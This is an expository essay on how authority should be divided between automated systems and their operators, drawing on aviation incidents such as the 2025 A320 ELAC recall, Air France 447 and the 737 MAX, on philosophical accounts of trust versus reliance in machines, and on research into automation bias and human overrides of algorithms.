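On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 with 124 people aboard was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's text on the unofficial site NTSB Reports (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, adds that the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected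 it. The movement probably happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other.

According to one early account, the aircraft fell 14,500 feet in five minutes. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that the crew began a precautionary descent before diverting to Tampa, so that figure probably includes the deliberate descent as well as the upset.

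On 28 November, Airbus warned airlines in *ATA 27* (2025) that one type of ELAC, a flight-control computer on the A320, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft. Earlier versions of the software did not have this weakness, so Airbus told airlines to reinstall the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Industry sources cited in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) put the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000, more than half the worldwide A320 fleet. For about two-thirds of them, the change meant only a brief grounding.

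Ladkin (2025), a specialist in system safety, could at first see only one way a software update could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation, which was by removing code that had protected the previous version. Daniels guesses that the L104 update introduced new functions without protecting the critical data they used. If he is right, whoever listed the data to protect left something off.

It is unclear which company made that mistake. Thales told Reuters that its computer met Airbus's specifications and that the function depended on software outside Thales's responsibility (Hepher, Lampert and Catchpole, 2025, *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*). Ten years earlier, Thales had said in *A320neo flight control computers certified* (2015) that it developed the ELAC and related computers "in partnership with Airbus". Both statements may be true, since a company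 can build a computer without writing all its software. But a pilot has no practical way to know who wrote which part.

The official explanation is still provisional. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) kept the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but allowed airlines to install later versions that Airbus approves. It still described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. The NTSB, whose inquiry remained open in late August 2026, likewise calls the software design a "possible contributing factor".

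### Makers and operators compared

A machine's makers have time to run thousands of simulations, ask colleagues to check for mistakes, and sleep before deciding, but they do not see the particular situation the operator faces. The A320's designers could not know that a crew would land at Warsaw on one wheel in a tailwind, while the crew could feel that the aircraft was on the ground.

Makers are also not aboard the aircraft. A pilot who makes a fatal mistake usually dies with the passengers, which gives almost all pilots a strong reason to be careful. Makers risk their reputations, their money and sometimes prosecution, but these risks can also give them a reason to play down a fault. However, makers can write specifications without the fear or lack of oxygen that can affect a pilot in an emergency.

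The biggest difference is that a maker's mistake affects a whole fleet. Suppose a dangerous situation will arise 500 times during the fleet's life. If pilots have authority, there is a 1 per cent chance each time that the pilot will mishandle it fatally. If the machine has authority, there is a 1 per cent chance that its makers wrote the wrong rule, in which case it will crash the aircraft every time. Both arrangements lead to five crashes on average if nobody corrects anything.

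The risks have very different shapes, however. With pilots in charge, and their errors independent, the chance of at least one crash is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

With the machine in charge, there is a 99 per cent chance of no crashes and a 1 per cent chance of 500. But makers can correct a bad rule across the fleet once they find it. If they always did so after two crashes, the average would fall from five to

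0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

Retraining pilots after a crash also helps, but it can't remove an error from all of them at once.

This is a strong argument for machine authority, as long as the makers find their mistakes and act on them quickly. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. In 2025, airlines removed L104 from most of the affected A320s within days, after an incident that killed nobody. A buyer deciding how much authority to give a machine should therefore also look at how its makers have handled earlier faults.

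### Operators depend on other people too

One objection is that operators depend on other people as much as machines do. Instructors teach them what to expect, and designers decide what their displays show. At Three Mile Island, the operators' training and a panel light both misled them.

Relying on an operator also means relying on the operator's instructors, who can teach a dangerous response. On 12 November 2001, the first officer of American Airlines Flight 587 pushed the left and right rudder pedals hard in alternation after his Airbus A300 met turbulence from another aircraft over New York. The loads broke off the tail fin, and 265 people died, five of them on the ground. The NTSB attributed the crash to his excessive use of the rudder, and said that the design of the rudder controls and parts of the airline's training programme had contributed.

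The objection is correct, but it extends the argument about makers rather than refuting it, because relying on anyone in a technical system means relying on many other people. Those people's choices constrain a machine more than a person, since a conventional program can do only what its instructions allow, while a trained person can notice that a lesson doesn't fit. The captain of Flight 1549 did well to depart from the checklist order. But people can also depart from good training, as another captain did near Buffalo when he pulled back on the controls during a stall warning.

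The objection also weakens a common argument for operator authority, that the operator is an independent check on the machine. The check is independent only if the operator's evidence comes from a different source than the machine's. On the Lion Air flight, one false sensor reading triggered both MCAS and several of the warnings that confused the crew.

### When nobody wrote the rule

In a *learned system*, a program fits the machine's behaviour to data, and no programmer writes the rule that links a situation to a response. Relying on the machine still means relying on its makers' judgment in choosing the data, the objective, the tests and the limits of use, even though none of them decided on the particular response.

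A system can learn something false from the data its makers choose. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system learned from hospital records that patients with asthma had a lower risk. Their risk looked lower because hospitals had often sent them straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. A hospital that followed the system's rule and sent them home would have taken away that care. Nobody wrote the rule, but the researchers had chosen records that reflected how doctors were already treating patients.

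The objective is the quantity that the system learns to predict or improve. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used American program that helped select patients for extra care. Its makers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The program may have predicted costs well, but its makers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, another example of Dijkstra's pleasantness problem.

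Makers also choose the test cases, the score the system must reach and the conditions in which people may use it. In the pneumonia project, the most accurate model was a neural network, whose rules people could not easily read. The researchers could have corrected the asthma error, but they decided not to use the network on patients because they feared it had learned other false rules they didn't know about. In other systems, makers put a written limit on the learned part, such as a maximum dose.

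So the argument applies to learned systems, but their makers have to make a different judgment. The engineers behind the A320's spoilers could read the rule for detecting a landing and argue about whether its 6.3-tonne threshold was too high. The makers of a neural network often cannot inspect its rule this way, so they have to judge whether their data and tests represent the conditions in which it will be used. Smith's gap between model and world remains, and it is harder to examine because nobody has written the model down in readable form.

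The argument assumes that people decide the machine's response beforehand. This assumption is weakest for a system that keeps learning while in use, because its response may come to differ from the one its makers tested. The makers still chose to let it change, and they can limit how far it changes or require new tests before a change takes effect. If they do neither, they are asking operators to rely on behaviour that no one has checked.

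## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

When a machine fails, a person who depended on it may think that it broke or that somebody wronged him. Many philosophers use this difference to separate trust from reliance, and several conclude that nobody can trust a machine in the full sense. Engineering psychologists, who treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance, do not usually draw the distinction. The dispute affects what a pilot or an airline should ask of a machine's makers before giving the machine authority.

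### Disappointment and betrayal

Much of the modern debate starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which uses the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used them as a clock. If Kant had overslept, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never promised to tell them the time. They relied on his habits, whereas trusting him, in Baier's sense, would have meant depending on his goodwill towards them.

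Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", which leaves room for a middle case between betrayal and disappointment. According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, most later philosophers ignored the difference between betraying people and merely letting them down. The distinction is useful here because a machine's maker can be careless without being treacherous.

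Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "one can only trust things that have wills," since only they can have goodwill (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). She counted firms and government bodies as having wills, and allowed that an artificial agent might too. On her view, a pilot can trust Boeing but can only rely on a flight computer that follows a fixed rule.

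The argument against trust in machines runs as follows:

1. To trust something is to depend on its goodwill, or on its honouring a commitment.
2. Machines have no goodwill and cannot make commitments.
3. So nobody can trust a machine. People who say they do are either speaking loosely about reliance or trusting the people behind it.

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out a similar argument before answering it. If the argument is right, calling a machine trustworthy or untrustworthy is a mistake, like giving a number a colour. The paper stresses that the argument does not conclude that machines are untrustworthy in the way a dishonest mechanic is.

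### One failure with three histories

Suppose an airline captain has flown the same type of aircraft for fifteen years. The aircraft has a hard limit that prevents stalls, and he has never wondered whether it works. One day this stall protection acts on false sensor readings and pushes the nose down, injuring people in the cabin.

The makers could have caused this failure through an honest oversight, if they reviewed and tested the design carefully but missed a rare combination of events, as Airbus did before Qantas Flight 72. They could instead have skipped a test to meet a deadline, or found a flaw and kept quiet about it.

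The aircraft does the same thing in each case, and the captain's attitude to it beforehand was the same. Yet he has a much stronger complaint about the hidden flaw than about the honest oversight, so the difference must lie in what people did. In Baier's terms, the honest oversight disappoints him, the people who skipped the test let him down, and the people who hid the flaw betray him.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that artificial intelligence can be relied on but not trusted. Ryan objects to a European Commission expert group's call for AI systems themselves, as well as their developers, to be trustworthy. In his analysis, someone who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent, and is vulnerable if that confidence is mistaken. A person who depends on a machine can meet all these conditions. But trust also requires that the other party could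 betray the person, and that the person expects it to act out of goodwill or commitment. Machines do not meet these further conditions, so Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

People can also rely on each other without trust. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal consequences. Women who know this can rely on him as long as the law is enforced. If he treated them badly, he would disappoint them but not betray them.

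Ryan also borrows an example from Herman Tavani that bears on final authority. A driver has to get his wife to hospital and tells his robot chauffeur to go through a red light. The robot refuses, because its job is to protect its passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no alternative. By the same reasoning, the computers on Flight 1549 could not have betrayed the captain when they limited how far he could raise the nose. If anyone wronged him, it was the people who chose the limit or failed to tell him about it.

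In a large company, there may be no single person to accuse. Ryan discusses an airline passenger who resents the airline for bad service without resenting any of its staff. The captain might likewise think the manufacturer betrayed him, even if no engineer there knew enough to see the danger. This view holds if a company can have commitments of its own, as Jones thought. Other philosophers think that trusting an organisation just means trusting its members. If they are right, and each department assumed another had dealt with the flaw, then perhaps nobody betrayed the captain.

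Baier also proposed that a relationship of trust is morally sound if, roughly, it would survive each side knowing what the other was counting on. The relationship between Boeing and the first 737 MAX pilots would probably have failed this test. Boeing was counting on the pilots to react quickly if MCAS activated falsely, and the pilots were counting on a manual that did not mention MCAS.

### The engineers behind the machine

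The idea that trust in a machine is really trust in people has difficulties. In *Trust in engineering*, Philip Nickel describes the relationship between users and engineers as "linear but indirect". Users rely directly on a bridge or a heart monitor, and engineers they will never meet "stand behind" it. He compares the engineers to the author and director of a play, who stay off stage but take most of the criticism.

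The public does not always direct its criticism at engineers. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, people blamed its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and lost confidence in the whole profession. Nickel observes that after Volkswagen's emissions fraud and the collapse of the Genoa motorway bridge, distrust seems to have fallen on companies and government regulators as well as, or instead of, engineers.

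In *Trust in Technological Systems*, Nickel (2011) doubts that an indirect relationship with engineers fully explains trust in automation. During the flight, the captain depends on something to limit the angle of attack, and no engineer does that. Nickel makes the same point about a car. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, but Honda's employees don't fire it. Nickel also objects that people rely indirectly on engineers when they use a bannister too, so the account doesn't explain what is special about automation.

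Neither objection seems decisive. The captain can rely on the computers to limit the angle of attack while trusting the engineers to design the limit carefully and tell him about any faults they find. Engineers do those things themselves, and the makers who skipped a test or hid a flaw failed to do them. Trusting the makers of a flight computer may be the same kind of trust as trusting the makers of a bannister, with more at stake and less that the user can check.

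Nickel later applied a version of the idea to medicine. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) explain that on this version a physician trusts an AI system by giving it some of her own authority to decide. She expects the system to do what it ought to do, but its developers, whom she trusts "through" it, are obliged to make sure it does. This fits aviation well, since an airline that buys an aircraft with hard limits gives the computers authority that its pilots would otherwise have. Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel's version seems to reduce to trust in the developers, and that the developers of a system that keeps learning may not be able to foresee what it will do.

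### Trust in the thing itself

Nickel also argues that people can trust an artifact directly, in a weaker sense than Baier's. They must think it is worth relying on and feel entitled to its performance. His evidence is that machines make people angry. A driver who had merely predicted that his car would start should only be puzzled when it doesn't, but drivers often get angry at their cars. Nickel thinks that a gambler has no grounds for anger at a coin that lands tails, but may reasonably be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine won't accept, since coins are for buying things.

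This kind of entitlement involves no claim against another person, so the captain can say that the stall protection was supposed to keep the aircraft safe, whether or not anyone is to blame. That fits the case where the fault was an honest oversight, since "disappointed" sounds too mild for a captain whose passengers have just been thrown against the ceiling. But people's anger is weak evidence that they are entitled to anything. Nickel claims only that the attitude exists and explains how people react, and he leaves open whether it is ultimately legitimate.

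C. Thi Nguyen departs further from Baier in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which describes a form of trust in which a person stops asking whether a thing can do its job. A climber who trusts his rope in this way stops thinking about whether it will hold. A New Statesman (2021) essay on the same idea gives the example of a couple's shared shopping list in Google Docs. The essay's writer buys whatever is on the list without asking who added each item, and so treats the spouse's decisions and the software's record like the writer's own memory. Such trust saves a great deal of effort, but it is dangerous because mistakes are accepted just as easily.

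On Nguyen's account, a captain who has never wondered about his stall protection trusts the protection itself, and he may feel betrayed when it fails. The New Statesman essay suggests that people say some objects have betrayed them because they have made those objects part of how they think and act. The failure of such an object is then more like a failure of one's own memory than a wrong forecast.

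But in all three histories, the captain had made the protection part of how he flew. If we say it betrayed him each time, "betrayed" no longer separates makers who missed a flaw from makers who hid one, and he needs another word for that difference. Nguyen can accept this, because he presents unquestioning trust as one distinctive form of trust among others. The Lion Air pilots are a harder case because they had never heard of MCAS. It is odd to say that they had stopped questioning it, although they may have stopped questioning the aircraft as a whole. Their best complaint is against the people who left MCAS out of the manual.

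Unlike the other accounts, Nguyen's separates trust in a machine from one's opinion of its makers. Some of the airline pilots in Bhana's survey relied on automation but deliberately kept doubting it. They may have thought highly of its makers, but in Nguyen's sense they did not trust the machine. Conversely, a pilot who thinks a manufacturer is dishonest may still trust its autothrottle in this sense, having stopped checking it because it has always worked. An airline that wants its pilots to watch the automation should therefore discourage unquestioning trust, however good the makers are.

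Andrea Ferrario and colleagues defend a similar view of medical AI. In their account, a physician begins by checking a system's recommendations and moves from reliance to trust when she is willing to use them without checking. Durán and Pozzi object that people can rely on something without constantly monitoring it. They define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment.

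Hard limits raise a further problem for any account of trust in the machine itself, because the captain cannot choose whether to rely on them. Nickel discusses people who live near a new nuclear plant and have doubts about its safety. They rely on the plant because they have little choice, so their reliance doesn't show that they trust it. He suggests that the question of whether they trust it makes more sense if it asks what they would accept if they were free to choose. Similarly, pilots may keep flying aircraft with hard limits, but this is poor evidence that they trust those limits.

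A few philosophers accept that trust requires something like a will but argue that machines can have it. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems, which they compare to a type of key once used in Berlin. Its owner could not take it out of the lock without locking the door. They count the key as a minimal agent because it helped enforce a rule. Durán and Pozzi question whether such agency could carry the responsibility that trust involves. Their doubt seems justified, since nobody would hold a key responsible for anything. By Jones's criterion, a machine could be trusted if it understood that a pilot was depending on it and could choose whether to let him down, but no flight computer comes close to that.

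### How a pilot can be justified without seeing the program

The captain can't read the stall protection's program, and wouldn't have time to check it if he could, whether he trusts the system or only relies on it. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked how anyone can be justified in believing what he cannot check. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If each author needed his own evidence for every step, nobody would know the result. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something because he has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it, and that deferring to an expert can therefore be more rational than thinking for oneself.

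The captain is in this position. He must now ask whether he has good reason to believe the people who say the program is sound, and no longer whether it is sound. He may have their testimony, a track record, or institutional backing.

The pilot gets this testimony from manuals and instructors. If an instructor learned about the stall protection on the manufacturer's course, his account doesn't independently confirm the manual's, because both come from the manufacturer. Testimony also can't help with a subject it leaves out, as the 737 MAX pilots found.

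The captain can see part of the stall protection's track record for himself, but most airline pilots hardly ever come close to a stall. Fifteen uneventful years therefore give him some reason to think that the protection won't act when it shouldn't, but almost no reason to think that it will act when it should.

Institutions can supply some of the evidence users need to trust a machine. Nickel recommends two kinds that users can grasp without calculating probabilities. One is that the makers will suffer an effective penalty if the machine fails. The other is that independent people who share the user's values have staked their reputations on it. A regulator's certificate can provide both if the regulator did the checking rather than leaving most of it to the manufacturer.

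In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel proposes two conditions for well-grounded trust in an automated system. The user must have some support for expecting it to perform competently, such as his own experience, the judgment of his peers or the designers' commitment to his interests. The system must also act on reasons that he would accept as good ones, given his own interests, if he knew them. The captain could meet the first condition for fifteen years and still fail the second without knowing it. If he learned that the computers might push the nose down because of one false sensor reading, he would reject that reason.

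Nickel argues that a user should have good reasons for trusting even a reliable machine, because, as Plato's *Meno* points out, a true belief without good reasons is easily lost. A pilot who trusts a protection only because nothing has gone wrong may lose all confidence in it after one incident on another airline's aircraft. Knowing how engineers tested it would help him judge whether the incident matters for his own flights.

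Even experts may be unable to read a learned system's program. One response is to make the system more transparent, often by using another program to explain its output. Durán and Pozzi point out that someone must then vouch for the second program, perhaps by using a third, and so on. They discuss an alternative called *computational reliabilism*, which Durán helped to develop. On this view, people can justify relying on a system that nobody can see inside by pointing to how it was built, tested and debated. For a new drug found with the help of AI, for example, the evidence would include clinical trials, disputes among scientists and testing by a drug regulator.

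Durán and Pozzi acknowledge two problems with this. A diagnostic system may count as reliable overall even though it tells a patient with cancer that he is healthy, and nobody knows how many kinds of evidence are enough. Users also face Hardwig's problem, since most of their evidence is somebody's report that the tests took place and went well.

### What to ask of the makers

How much a buyer should rely on a machine's test results depends on whether the people who produced them would have reported bad ones. The buyer therefore can't ignore those people's character, which suggests that trust in machines is more than well-founded reliance. Hardwig argued in a 1991 paper that an expert's moral character matters to whether others should believe him.

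Suppose that one design in ten has a serious flaw, and that thorough testing finds 90 per cent of these flaws. An honest maker reports whatever it finds, while a dishonest maker always reports a clean result. After a clean report from an honest maker, the chance of a serious flaw is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If a dishonest maker gives the same report, the chance of a fault is still 10 per cent. A buyer who thinks the maker is 80 per cent likely to be honest should put the chance of a fault at about 3 per cent. But if an outside laboratory repeats the tests just as thoroughly and finds no fault, the chance falls to 1.1 per cent even if the maker is dishonest.

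Independent testing can therefore partly replace the maker's good faith. Good faith matters most where outsiders can't repeat the maker's tests or don't know what to look for. It is never enough alone, because honest makers also miss flaws. There is no sign that the engineers who designed the A330's stall protection hid anything, but people on Flight 72 were still badly hurt.

Penalties can also make up for a lack of good faith. Nickel counts them as a sound reason for trust, because they give makers an interest in serving users. Ryan, following Potter's example of the employer, would have to say that they support only reliance. Whether this is called trust or reliance matters less to the captain than where penalties stop working. A company that is honest only because it fears punishment has reason to report the flaws that inspectors are likely to find and hide the rest, which a company that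 takes its obligations to pilots seriously will also report.

Zanotti and colleagues think a buyer should ask about more than reliability and openness, because makers also make choices about values. They cite skin-cancer detectors that performed well in general but significantly worse on dark skin. Ryan could reply that such a detector is simply unreliable for some patients, but that reply does not apply to respect for human autonomy, another item on their list. How far a machine should be able to overrule a competent pilot is partly a question about values, so test results alone cannot answer it.

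The distinction between disappointment and betrayal also affects what people should do after an accident. If the manufacturer made an honest mistake, correcting it may be enough, and people can still believe what the manufacturer says about the rest of the aircraft. If it hid the flaw, everything else it has reported is in doubt. In November 2019, after the two MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft and began issuing them itself.

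## Whether operators can tell when to overrule the machine

However carefully a buyer questions a machine's makers, some of their mistakes will remain when it enters service. The usual safeguard is an operator who can overrule the machine, but this works only if the operator can recognise when the machine is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes such errors harder to recognise.

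### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate him. The designer automates everything he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the remaining tasks, whether or not people do them well. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

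Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct himself. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. He will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own last adjustment. And he usually takes over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

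Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

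Monitoring is also difficult. Studies of vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used to detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

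Bainbridge's most serious objection is that monitoring the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why the operator's view of what is acceptable should prevail.

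The objection is most convincing when the computer has good data and the right rule, and less convincing when a sensor or the specification is wrong, because the operator may have information the computer lacks, as the captain of Qantas Flight 72 did.

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, well-practised manual responses could give operators more time.

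### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. At night, while it was cruising at 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected inconsistent airspeeds, disconnected the autopilot and switched out of normal law, the flight-control mode that includes stall protection. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

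According to the BEA's final report, published in 2012, the aircraft would have stayed roughly level with hardly any input from the pilots, and the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the pilot flying moved the stick rapidly from side to side and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11° in ten seconds. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft was still climbing and losing speed.

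The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot applied full thrust and pulled back again. The warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. Nobody identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

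The design of the warning made the stall harder to recognise. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. BEA also found that other crews in similar incidents had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false.

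The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, so he had probably spent most of that time watching an autopilot in the cruise. That fits Bainbridge's account. However, neither co-pilot had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so they may never have learned the skill, rather than losing it to automation. BEA recommended regular, mandatory exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude.

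The crew failed to take over competently and disregarded a correct stall warning. The warning could only alert them, not intervene. The protection that could have stopped the pilot from pulling back too far was lost when the speed readings it depended on failed.

### When people take back control

Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on how people decide whether to take over from automation, often using a simulated milk pasteurising plant. Participants could leave its pumps and heaters on automatic or run them by hand, and the experimenters introduced faults.

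*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two such experiments. Participants based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and did the work themselves when they distrusted it.

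Operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. An operator who trusts a machine too much therefore sees less of the evidence that this trust is misplaced.

John Lee and Neville Moray (1994) added self-confidence to this picture. In their experiments, people generally used the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and otherwise ran the plant by hand. Lee's dissertation behind that paper, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that trust, self-confidence and individual bias together explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. So an operator whose trust in the machine is well calibrated will still override it if he overrates his own skill.

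Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Muir and Moray had reported that trust begins as faith in a machine and only later depends on how dependable and predictable it is. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that their earlier replication did not confirm this sequence. In that replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and the undergraduate participants used automatic control more than the original participants had. None of these experiments put anyone in danger, so they show how people divide control when a mistake leads to a poor score.

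### Missed events and wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. It leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which the operator follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it.

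Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both. Their participants were 80 student volunteers using a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had only the instruments. The others also had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, but occasionally missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the instruments were always right.

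When the computer failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students with instruments alone. The students using the computer followed its wrong instructions about 65 per cent of the time. Both groups could see the instruments, so these students had all the evidence they needed to overrule the computer.

Reliability can make people less watchful. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but 33 per cent when it stayed constant.

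Professional pilots make the same errors, at least in simulators. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation failed. Almost all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although other instruments showed that the engine was running normally. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their decisions made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

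A second person may not help much either. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow wrong instructions. Two people who rely on the same computer are not independent checks on it, though the experiment doesn't refute Rutten and colleagues' evidence for keeping a second pilot.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to see what happens as machines take over more of a task. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when a system went beyond analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions.

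It is uncertain how far this applies to trained operators. Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulators and did not find the trade-off. The operators' training and teamwork may have protected them, or the effects may have been too small to detect in such a complicated setting. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence that the loss can happen than of its size in a real control room.

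### Meehl and the broken leg

Even an attentive operator may override the machine in the wrong cases. Psychologists have long studied a similar problem, in which a formula and an expert make predictions about the same people.

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs information about a person in his head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the information the same way every time. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training and response to treatment, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

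William Grove and colleagues (2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

Meehl allowed an important exception. Suppose a formula reliably predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. An observer who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, but their effect is obvious.

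Meehl's "broken leg" exception, which allows an expert to overrule a formula because of a decisive fact it omits, resembles the case for operator authority. But Meehl warned that experts invoke the exception too often. The fact must be clearly established as well as clearly decisive, and most of the reasons experts give for departing from a formula are weaker than that.

A calculation shows how selective an operator has to be. Suppose a machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 decisions. The operator correctly overrides 30 of those errors, but also overrides 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, or about 48. The total number of errors rises from 50 to

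20 + 48 = 68.

If makers improve the machine so that it is wrong only five times in 1,000, the same operator corrects three errors and adds about 50 new ones. The better the machine becomes, the more certain the operator has to be before overruling it. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. When they aren't, the loss-based threshold for dividing authority applies instead.

Most of the studies in these reviews concerned slow predictions by experts who had the same information as the formula or somewhat more. They provide little evidence about a captain who can see that his instruments contradict each other, but they cast doubt on a general feeling that a particular case is different.

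### Overrides in real work

A few studies have looked at overrides by people doing their ordinary jobs. Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues (2018) examined 15 firms that used a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire lower-ranked applicants, and those who did so more often ended up with workers who left sooner. In a study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2023) estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better.

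Doctors and other prescribers seem to be right about half the time when they override medical alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied more than 157,000 warnings about prescriptions for outpatients. Prescribers overrode 53 per cent of them, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides in a sample appropriate. Blocking every override would have prevented some bad prescriptions but also held up many sound ones.

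At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers use a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about the families, which may have helped them notice that a score didn't match the case. So people can catch a machine's errors when they have separate evidence and time to consider it.

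People may also stop using a good machine because they have seen it fail. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done on their course. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

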